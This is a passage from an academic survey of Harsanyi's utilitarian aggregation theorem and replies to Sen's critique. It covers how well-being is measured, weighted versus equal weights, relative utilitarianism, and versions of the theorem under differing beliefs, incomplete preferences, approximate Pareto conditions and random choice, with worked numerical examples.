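Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, uses this idea to defend Harsanyi. Suppose someone asks whether a cube-shaped box that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. It does if the phrase refers to the length of a side, but not if it refers to volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which is meant. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. People knew which lives were better, but their use of the word didn't determine a single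 scale for the differences. On this view, Harsanyi was free to make the word more precise by tying it to vNM utility. Whether vNM utility is "really" well-being then has no definite answer, and Sen was wrong to expect Harsanyi to give one.

Greaves considers other scales, such as counting the levels of happiness between two states or measuring the activity of neurons. But these might not track how much a change matters to a person's life, whereas a scale based on lotteries does so at least roughly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list further options, including one from health economics. If two years with a chronic illness are as good as one year in full health, a year with the illness gets a value of 1/2. If failure meant death, the same patient might accept a risky cure only if it had at least a 70% chance of success, which gives the illness a vNM utility of 0.7. The first method assumes that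 well-being adds up over time, and the second that risk aversion reflects well-being.

This disagreement between reasonable methods supports Greaves's claim that the word is indeterminate. The most serious rival is a direct ranking of changes, in which a person judges whether moving from x to y would benefit them more than moving from z to w. If such judgements are precise enough, they fix a scale without lotteries, and Sen's question has an answer.

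Even if Greaves is right, only part of the dispute is verbal. Someone might think that the coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth 2.5 to each person and that (10, 0) is as good as (2.5, 2.5). We can call them a prioritarian or, after changing the scale, a utilitarian, without changing their choices. Someone else might think that the toss is worth 5 to each person but that (5, 5) is better than (10, 0). If they also rank (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally, they must reject one of Harsanyi's premises, and no new definition of well-being will remove the disagreement.

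### Starting from a utilitarian ranking

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take the opposite approach to Greaves. They grant Sen an independent measure of well-being and ask what follows if Harsanyi's premises also apply to a classical utilitarian who uses it. Their main theorem concerns ways of dividing goods among people and has these premises:

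- Each person has continuous vNM preferences over lotteries.
- A utilitarian observer assigns everyone a level of well-being in each outcome and ranks outcomes without risk by the sum.
- These levels rank outcomes in the order each person prefers them. They need not match the person's vNM utilities in any other way.
- Well-being changes continuously as the division of goods changes, and people's levels can vary independently of one another.
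- The utilitarian's ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

Any observer who satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference, utilitarian or not, therefore ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of these levels of well-being. The weights are unique once the scale of social utility is fixed, and they are positive if the observer satisfies strong Pareto.

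The main idea of the proof can be shown with two people, Ann and Bob. By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of their vNM utilities. If one unit of well-being moves from Bob to Ann, total well-being stays the same, so the utilitarian is indifferent, and Ann's weighted gain in vNM utility must equal Bob's weighted loss. If Bob starts from the same level as before but Ann starts from a different one, Bob's loss is the same, so Ann's gain must be the same too. A unit of well-being therefore adds the same amount to Ann's vNM utility at every level, which means her vNM utility is a linear function of her well-being. The same argument applies to Bob. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises maximises a weighted sum of these vNM utilities, and therefore a weighted sum of well-being.

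The last premise excludes the square-root case. A utilitarian thinks that (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) are equally good, so by independence a coin toss between the first two is as good as (5, 5). But in the square-root case, each person is indifferent between the toss and 2.5 for certain, so by Pareto indifference the toss is as good as (2.5, 2.5), which is worse than (5, 5).

Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi could not consistently reject this premise, and they know of no other utilitarian theorist who would. But a utilitarian might have a reason to reject it. Suppose society can give everyone 5 units of well-being for certain, or toss one coin that gives everyone either 11 or 0, and everyone prefers the certain 5 because they are risk-averse about their own well-being. A utilitarian might still choose the toss because its expected total is higher, at 5.5 per person. That choice violates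 the Pareto principle for lotteries, but it isn't incoherent.

The theorem works equally well for prioritarians. If the observer in the second premise ranks outcomes by the sum of the square roots of well-being, the same proof shows that those square roots are vNM utilities, and that every observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises maximises a weighted sum of them. The last premise can't hold for both this observer and a utilitarian one, and people's attitudes to risk determine which of them can satisfy it. Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore achieve their stated aim of showing that Harsanyi's theorem is relevant to utilitarianism, but their argument gives no reason to be a utilitarian instead of a prioritarian. They say that they are answering Sen's critique, not trying to justify utilitarianism.

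Greaves objects that Fleurbaey and Mongin's starting point makes no sense if "well-being" has no definite meaning apart from vNM utility. This objection is only as strong as the case that it has no such meaning. Fleurbaey and Mongin's approach is the more effective one against Sen because it accepts his assumption that we can judge differences in welfare by introspection.

### From weighted utilities to equal treatment

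None of these replies shows that the weights are equal. Greaves concedes that Harsanyi has established at most weighted utilitarianism. To derive equal weights, we also need a way to compare different people's well-being and a principle of impartiality.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose raising Ann from 2 to 6 adds 0.6 to social utility, and raising Bob from 2 to 6 adds 0.4. Then it is better to have Ann at 6 and Bob at 2 than the reverse, which violates impartiality. The two increases in social utility must therefore be equal, and the same holds for any other pair of levels. Once we include the weights in people's utility functions, Ann's and Bob's functions can differ only by a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

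This argument requires only comparisons of levels, such as that Ann at 6 is as well off as Bob at 6. But it doesn't make social utility the sum of well-being. The common function could still be the square root, so an impartial society could still be prioritarian. Utilitarianism therefore also needs Bernoulli's hypothesis, or something like it, to make the common function linear. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, points out more generally that a sum presupposes much more than numbers we can compare between people. If well-being allowed only comparisons of who is better off than whom, there would be no fact about whether one person's gain exceeded another's loss.

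### Weights that change with people's tastes

Sen's second objection was that Harsanyi's theorem gives weights for one set of utility functions, and the weights may be different for another set. For example, a society could give three times the usual weight to anyone whose favourite entertainment is opera. Whatever people's tastes are, the society would maximise some weighted sum and satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. But Bob's weight would fall if he came to prefer another entertainment to opera, whereas a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight whatever they like.

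Mongin's 1994 paper answers this objection by considering all possible sets of vNM utility functions together. The theorem concerns a rule that takes in everyone's utility function and ranks the lotteries. It assumes:

- The rule works for every set of vNM utility functions.
- Every social ranking it produces satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
- It satisfies Pareto indifference.
- Its ranking of two lotteries depends only on people's utilities from those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
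- There are at least three outcomes, none of which is a mixture of the others.

It follows that the rule always uses the same weights. They are unique up to a common factor and positive under strong Pareto.

The proof begins with a version of the welfarism theorem. Suppose the rule gives Ann and Bob weights of 0.6 and 0.4 under one set of utility functions and 0.3 and 0.7 under another. It then ranks an option with utilities (1, 0) above one with (0, 1) in the first case and below it in the second. This violates welfarism, because the utilities are the same in both cases. The usual proof assigns whatever utilities it needs to the options, but here the utility of a mixture depends on the utilities of its parts. If there are three outcomes that aren't mixtures of one another, we can still choose their utilities freely and then calculate the rest. Once there is a single ordering of all utility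 profiles, the expected-utility axioms imply that it ranks them by a weighted sum with fixed weights.

Mongin also found that, given welfarism, independence is equivalent to the axiom that permits a common unit with separate zeros. For example, mixing each of the profiles (3, 6) and (5, 5) half and half with (10, 0) gives (6.5, 3) and (7.5, 2.5). Halving everyone's utility and then adding 5 to Ann's gives the same profiles. Every mixture likewise multiplies everyone's utility by the same number and then adds a separate constant for each person. If such changes never affect the ranking, neither does mixing. Conversely, we can produce any such change by mixing two profiles with a suitable third, or by reversing a mixture.

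Someone who accepts welfarism and independence is committed to ranking profiles by differences in utility and ignoring who is worse off. Mongin suggests using the theorem against people who accept Harsanyi's premises but become Rawlsians when they discuss income distribution. Conversely, anyone who is confident that levels of well-being matter has a reason to reject either independence for society or welfarism.

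Because of this equivalence, anonymity turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one. d'Aspremont and Mongin show that strong Pareto, anonymity and independence together give the utilitarian ordering of utility profiles. Replacing independence with separate zeros gives the 1977 theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers. Continuity isn't needed as a separate premise, because anonymity and independence imply it. d'Aspremont and Mongin keep everyone's preferences fixed and vary only the vNM functions that represent them, so equal weights don't require us to imagine people with different tastes.

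Mongin's theorem fully answers Sen's second objection, but it relies on the utility functions themselves, not just the preferences they represent. If we double the numbers in Ann's function, her preferences stay the same, but with fixed weights the social ranking may change. The numbers must therefore contain information that isn't in her preferences, namely how her gains compare with Bob's. If we require the social ranking to depend only on preferences, and keep Mongin's other conditions and strong Pareto, one person must be a dictator, as in Arrow's impossibility theorem. If Ann and Bob both had positive weights and disagreed about two options, we could make society side with Ann by multiplying her utilities by a large enough number, even though her preferences hadn't changed.

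### Whether the theorem needs comparisons between people

Harsanyi's original theorem starts from fixed preferences, so it is less clear whether it involves any comparison of Ann's well-being with Bob's. Broome argued that it presupposes such comparisons. Society's ranking must be complete, so it has to rank options that help Ann and hurt Bob, which he thought requires weighing one person's good against the other's. Mongin agrees that the premises contain a hidden assumption about comparisons but doubts that completeness is its only source, since even an incomplete ranking can involve weighing some people's gains against others' losses.

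The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought instead that comparisons of different people's gains follow from the theorem. If we know everyone's preferences and a social ranking we judge to be fair, we can work out these comparisons from the weights. Harsanyi thought that society must act as if it made such comparisons even if it has no factual basis for them, just as a rational gambler must act as if every event had a probability.

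Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies such comparisons, because the weights have units. A shop that sells rice by the kilo and ribbon by the metre can add up a bill without comparing kilos with metres, because each price converts a quantity into money. In the same way, each person's weight converts their utility into social utility. If a banana for Ann has a social utility of 0.6 and one for Bob has 0.4, it doesn't follow that Ann benefits more, since society might favour her for being first in the queue.

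Nebel seems right about the weighted sum. Broome's argument shows that society must choose between Ann and Bob, but not that it must choose by comparing how much each benefits. Jeffrey's argument works only if we already know that a fair ranking gives equal gains equal importance.

We can't say that Ann's and Bob's weights are equal until we express their utilities in the same unit, just as we can't say that a price per kilo equals a price per metre. So ordinary utilitarianism, which weights everyone equally, requires comparisons between people's utilities, but weighted utilitarianism doesn't.

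### Relative utilitarianism

One way to get a common unit is to give everyone a utility of 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. Relative utilitarianism adds up these scaled vNM utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their version allows the social ranking of two options to depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other, as measured by comparing both with further options.

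For example, suppose a town can build a library, a road or a stadium.

| | Library | Road | Stadium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob at first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob as a football fan | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

At first the library and the road tie with a total of 1 each. Then Bob becomes a football fan and would give up the road for any gamble that offers more than a 40% chance of the stadium and otherwise the library. The road's total falls to 0.4, so the library now ranks above it, although neither Ann nor Bob has changed their mind about which of the two is better. This violates Arrow's own version of the condition, under which the social ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. Dhillon and Mertens consider the change reasonable because the road is now a smaller part of what is at stake for Bob.

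Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's. It requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries if Ann prefers one, Bob prefers the other equally strongly on their scales from 0 to 1, and everyone else is indifferent. If Ann gains 0.2 and Bob loses 0.2, social utility changes by 0.2 times the difference between their weights. This change must be zero, so the weights must be equal. The proof also assumes independent prospects, which makes such a conflict possible for any two people. It uses only a single set of preferences, which Karni and Weymark point out Mongin had thought impossible. They avoid Sen and Weymark's objection by openly making the moral judgement that society should count strength of preference measured in this way.

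That judgement is questionable. Suppose three colleagues must choose between a warm office and a cool one. The cold gives Ann severe joint pain, while Bob and Cara find warmth slightly unpleasant. With only two options, relative utilitarianism is equivalent to majority voting, because it counts each person's better option as 1 and their worse option as 0. The cool office therefore wins by 2 to 1, despite Ann's pain.

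The result improves if the scales cover a wider range of possible lives. If 0 stands for a terrible illness and 1 for an excellent life, the warm office might raise Ann's utility by 0.3 and lower Bob's and Cara's by 0.01 each, so the warm office wins easily. But a wider range doesn't help when people's best possible lives are very different. Suppose one patient can gain at most three months of life and another can gain fifty years. If each patient's worst option is to gain nothing, the largest possible gain counts as 1 for both. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they don't. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who in 1938 defended this assumption as an ethical principle rather than a scientific one. But we can respect people equally without valuing three months of life as much as fifty years.

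The weights depend on the unit in which utility is measured. According to *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and the rule that maximises the product of utilities all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit they use. If the unit is a small amount of money, an extra dollar counts the same for rich and poor, as it does when economists average compensating variations.

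We could instead set 0 and 1 at the same two conditions for everyone, such as constant severe pain and full health. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes a general version of the scaling, in which any "good" and "bad" options can be the end points, although economists usually choose the best and the worst. Using the same conditions for everyone would help Ann in the office and the patient who could gain fifty years. But we would be assuming that the difference between severe pain and full health matters equally to everyone, which is itself a comparison of well-being between people.

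## What survives when the premises are weakened

No real society meets all the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem exactly. Economists have relaxed them one at a time, which shows how much the weighted-sum result depends on each.

### Different beliefs

People who want the same things often favour different policies because they expect different results. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, each person has their own probabilities for events as well as a utility function for outcomes. An option assigns an outcome to every state of the world, and each person ranks options by expected utility.

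If society ranks options in this way too, the Pareto principle leads to a contradiction. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, Bob thinks it is 0.2, and their utilities have equal weight. They consider a bet that moves one unit of utility from Bob to Ann if it rains, and from Ann to Bob if it doesn't. Each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units, so by weak Pareto the bet is better than no bet. But the bet leaves the sum of their utilities unchanged whether or not it rains, so society must be indifferent, whatever probability it assigns to rain. If the weights are unequal, we can adjust the stakes until the weighted gains and losses cancel out. Society can avoid the conflict only by giving one person all the weight, and by a similar argument it must then adopt that person's probabilities too. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result of this kind in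 1979, and Mongin proved one for Savage's theory in 1995.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the Pareto principle. They imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each man, winning has a utility of 1, not fighting 0 and dying −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so both expect a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 from the duel and prefer to fight. With equal weights, though, the duel has a total utility of −4 whoever wins. If the two men agreed on the chances, at least one would give himself no more than an even chance of winning and would refuse. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that an agreement based on contradictory beliefs is no reason for society to approve the duel, not that society should forbid it.

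One weaker premise restricts Pareto indifference to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. This condition holds if and only if society's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions (plus a constant) and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities, with weights that sum to one. Stronger Pareto conditions rule out negative weights. The two sets of weights can differ, so society may give someone's interests full weight while ignoring their forecasts.

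Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines what society believes when people disagree. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of 1/2. Everyone is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it doesn't, so society must be indifferent too and give the event a probability of 1/2. Gilboa and colleagues assume that events can be divided as finely as we like, which lets them extend this argument to show that society's probability for any event depends only on people's probabilities for it and preserves mixtures. As in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, society's probability must then be a weighted sum of people's probabilities.

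Even agreed probabilities can mislead, a problem Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance". Suppose a prize is in one of four boxes, Ann knows that box 1 is empty, and Bob knows that box 2 is empty. Ann gives boxes 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 1/3 each, and Bob does the same for boxes 1, 3 and 4. Both therefore think the prize has a one-in-three chance of being in box 1 or box 2, and both are indifferent between opening those two boxes and a one-in-three chance of the same prize on a roulette wheel. The restricted condition requires society to be indifferent as well, even though their combined information shows that both boxes are empty.

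Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, discuss two responses. Franz Dietrich proved a similar theorem in 2021 in which society takes a geometric average of people's probabilities. In the example, boxes 1 and 2 get √(0 × 1/3) = 0, and boxes 3 and 4 get 1/2 each after rescaling. Pivato and Tchouante prefer to leave society's beliefs open, because they regard the choice of beliefs as a factual problem and the choice of a social utility function as an ethical one. They use events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probability. For example, people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but almost all will give its third decimal place about a one-in-ten chance of being 7, and agree even more closely about later places. A Pareto condition that applies only in the limit, as this disagreement vanishes, is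 enough to make society's utility function a weighted sum, without restricting society's beliefs.

### Incomplete preferences

Suppose Ann isn't sure how much she likes apples. On a scale where a coconut is worth 0 and a banana is worth 1, she thinks an apple could be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.6. We can represent her preferences by a set of utility functions, one for each value in this range. She ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. She prefers an apple to a 30% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), but she can't compare an apple with a 50% chance of a banana.

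Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, let both people and society have sets of utility functions. Under semistrong Pareto, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set, and the weights can differ across society's functions. Society can therefore be unsure about people's utilities, the weights, or both.

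Even if everyone's own preferences are complete, society may have a set of lists of weights rather than a single list. Society then ranks profile x at least as high as y only if every list gives x at least as large a weighted sum. If the set contains all of Δ, x ranks at least as high as y only when nobody is worse off in x, so society can't rank any two of A, B and C. Worst-case weighting with the same set gives maximin, which is a complete ranking.

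With only Pareto indifference, some of the weights can be negative, which allows stranger rankings. For example, society could subtract the function that gives Ann's apple 0.4 from the one that gives it 0.6. The difference is 0.2 for an apple and 0 for a banana or a coconut, so society would prefer to give Ann an apple just because she isn't sure what it is worth to her.

Semistrong Pareto also allows society to be more decisive than its members. Suppose Ann and Bob will eat the same fruit, and both value an apple at somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Society may value it at 0.6 and rank it above an even chance of a banana or a coconut, although neither Ann nor Bob does. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) prevents this by adding the condition that society must not consider one lottery at least as good as another if nobody does. Under this condition,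 if Ann prefers a road to a library and Bob can't decide, society may prefer the road or reserve judgment, but it may not rank the library at least as high.

Kurata and Nakamura assume that one outcome is better than another according to every utility function in everyone's set. Their condition then holds if and only if, whichever function we pick from each person's set, some weighted sum of the chosen functions is one of society's utility functions. Danan and colleagues' theorem has the converse requirement, that every social function come from some combination of individual functions. If everyone has the same set, the two conditions together give society that set too, apart from changes of unit and zero. A government may still have to choose between the apple and the gamble, even though neither ranks as better.

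### Small violations of the Pareto conditions

Nascimento proved that if society's utility never falls by more than ε when nobody becomes worse off, it is within ε/2 of some weighted sum of people's utilities with non-negative weights. The converse is also true, and for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the distance to the closest such sum is exactly half the largest such fall.

In the earlier fruit example, social utility was 0.6 if only Ann got a banana, 0.4 if only Bob did, and 0.7 if both did. A coin toss over who gets the only banana has a social utility of 0.5, while a coin toss that gives bananas to both or neither has 0.35. Ann and Bob are indifferent between the two tosses, so the difference of 0.15 is a violation, the largest possible in this example. The closest weighted sum has weights of 0.45 for Ann and 0.25 for Bob and a constant of 0.075. It is off by exactly 0.075 for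 each of the four outcomes.

The size of ε matters only relative to the range of society's utility, since doubling that utility doubles ε. The theorem can measure how far ex post maximin is from utilitarianism. Suppose each of n people ends up with 0 or 1. If one person, chosen at random, gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, each person has a chance of (n − 1)/n of getting 1, but ex post maximin values the lottery at 0. If each person has the same chance but either everyone gets 1 or everyone gets 0, it values the lottery at (n − 1)/n. A weighted sum gives both lotteries the same value, so the closest one is wrong by (n − 1)/2n. This error is 1/4 for two people and almost 1/2 for a million, where a constant of 1/2 that ignores everyone's utility does about as well. Harsanyi's conclusion is stable under small departures from the Pareto conditions, but in a large society an egalitarian's departures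 can be as large as the scale allows.

Approximation also eases the conflict over beliefs. Suppose everyone's utility function is within ε/2 of Ann's. Then the average of people's expected utilities, each computed with that person's own probabilities, is within ε/2 of the expected utility computed with Ann's utility function and everyone's average probabilities. Society can therefore approximately adopt Ann's tastes without letting any one person determine its beliefs.

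### Without expected utility

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, drop completeness, continuity and independence for both people and society. They start from a single ranking of prospects, which are lotteries over how well off a person will be. This ranking applies to everyone, so it already includes comparisons between people. They then add three axioms:

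- **Anteriority:** if each person faces the same prospect in two lotteries, the lotteries are equally good.
- **Reduction to Prospects:** if everyone is certain to end up equally well off, society ranks lotteries as an individual would.
- **Two-Stage Anonymity:** if a lottery is one part of a mixture, rearranging who gets what within that part makes no difference.

With a fixed winner, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0. By Two-Stage Anonymity, this is as good as the fair draw, in which a coin toss decides which of them gets the 1. In shared luck, a coin toss decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 or 0 in both the fair draw and shared luck, so the two are equally good by Anteriority. By Reduction to Prospects, society ranks shared luck as an individual would rank an even chance of 1 or 0.

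In general, society must rank every lottery as an individual would rank an equal chance of taking each person's place. Harsanyi's impartial observer follows the same rule, but McCarthy and colleagues derive it without assuming a veil of ignorance. The ranking of profiles then depends on how an individual evaluates risk. In rank-dependent utility theory, a person values a lottery by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each increase in utility to the next outcome up, multiplied by r(t), where t is the probability of doing at least that well. With r(t) = t², an equal chance of the three utilities in B is worth 3 + 3 × (2/3)² + 6 × (1/3)² = 5.

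| Risk function | Weights from worst-off to best-off | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(t) = t | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 5 | 7 | 8.67 |
| r(t) = t² | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 5 | 5 | 4.89 |
| r(t) = 0 for t below 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The first row is the utilitarian ordering, the second uses the Gini weights, and the last is maximin. Any anonymous ranking of profiles without risk is compatible with the three axioms. McCarthy and colleagues note that the risk functions with the best empirical support are S-shaped. With these functions, some transfers from the well-off to the even better-off would count as improvements in a large society, which is a reason not to base a society's concern for inequality on people's attitudes to risk.

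The main part of utilitarianism that survives is its indifference to how luck is distributed. Society still ranks the fixed winner, the fair draw and shared luck equally, so Diamond's objection about fair chances still applies. But the Pareto principle can fail. Suppose that r(t) = t² and Bob has 1 whatever happens. Ann prefers 0.3 for certain to an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.25 to her. Society values the certain option at 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/2)² = 0.475 and the gamble at (3/4)² = 0.5625, so it prefers the gamble even though Ann prefers the certain option and Bob is unaffected.

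McCarthy and colleagues prove that if the three axioms hold for societies of every finite size and the ranking of prospects is complete, then strong Pareto, separability and independence (restricted to rational probabilities) are equivalent. Strong Pareto therefore implies this form of independence and, with continuity, ranking by the sum of expected utilities. So someone who rejects independence but wants to keep strong Pareto has to give up one of the three axioms, most likely Two-Stage Anonymity, since the other two are weak Pareto conditions.

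Welfare weights can also reappear as several lists instead of one. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer 2026) considers a planner who cares only about the probabilities of different payoffs to people, never objects to higher payoffs, and doesn't change a ranking when the same independent risk is added to both options. This planner calculates a weighted sum of payoffs for each list of weights, adjusts each sum for risk, and averages the results. When there is no risk, the planner's choices reveal only the average of the lists. For example, a planner who uses only the weights (1/2, 1/2) ranks all certain payoffs in the same way as one who averages the results for the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if both are averse to risk, only the second values a coin toss between the payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 1) at less than 1/2.

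### Choices in place of preferences

People's choices don't reveal how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey therefore aggregate how often people choose each option. In their model, a person's vNM utility function varies at random, and the person chooses the best lottery on a menu according to the current function. A "person" can also be a group whose members have different but fixed preferences. The planner's choices can be random too.

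Their Pareto condition applies to the probabilities of choices. If everyone is at least twice as likely to choose x as y from some menu, the planner must be too. The planner's probabilities must also satisfy any other linear inequality that everyone's satisfy. If people are almost never indifferent, this condition holds if and only if the planner's distribution of utility functions is a weighted average of people's distributions. The weights are non-negative, sum to one and are the same for every menu. In effect, the planner picks a person at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and lets that person choose.

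Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another prefer policy a to policy b. With equal weights, the planner chooses a with probability 0.6. A utilitarian who gives everyone a utility of 1 or −1 from a and 0 from b would always choose a, because the two groups' average utilities from a are 0.8 and −0.4. Always choosing a violates the new Pareto condition, since both groups choose b at least 10% of the time. If preferences in the second group are three times as strong, its average becomes −1.2 and the utilitarian switches to b, but the planner's random rule still chooses a with probability 0.6.

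The planner therefore doesn't need to know how strong people's preferences are, but this is an advantage only when nobody can find out. In the earlier office example, the cold causes Ann severe joint pain and her two colleagues slightly prefer it, yet equal weights give her only a one-in-three chance of a warm office.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey also use the theorem to justify judging price changes by the median compensating variation instead of the mean. If the planner gives everyone equal weight, the median is the payment at which the planner would choose the old and new prices equally often. Suppose new prices benefit two people by $300 each and cost three others $100 each. The mean is a gain of $60, but the median is a loss of $100. Using the median can protect a majority from a policy that mainly benefits a few people, but it doesn't protect a minority in the same way. If three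 people gain $10 each and two lose $1,000 each, the median is a gain of $10.
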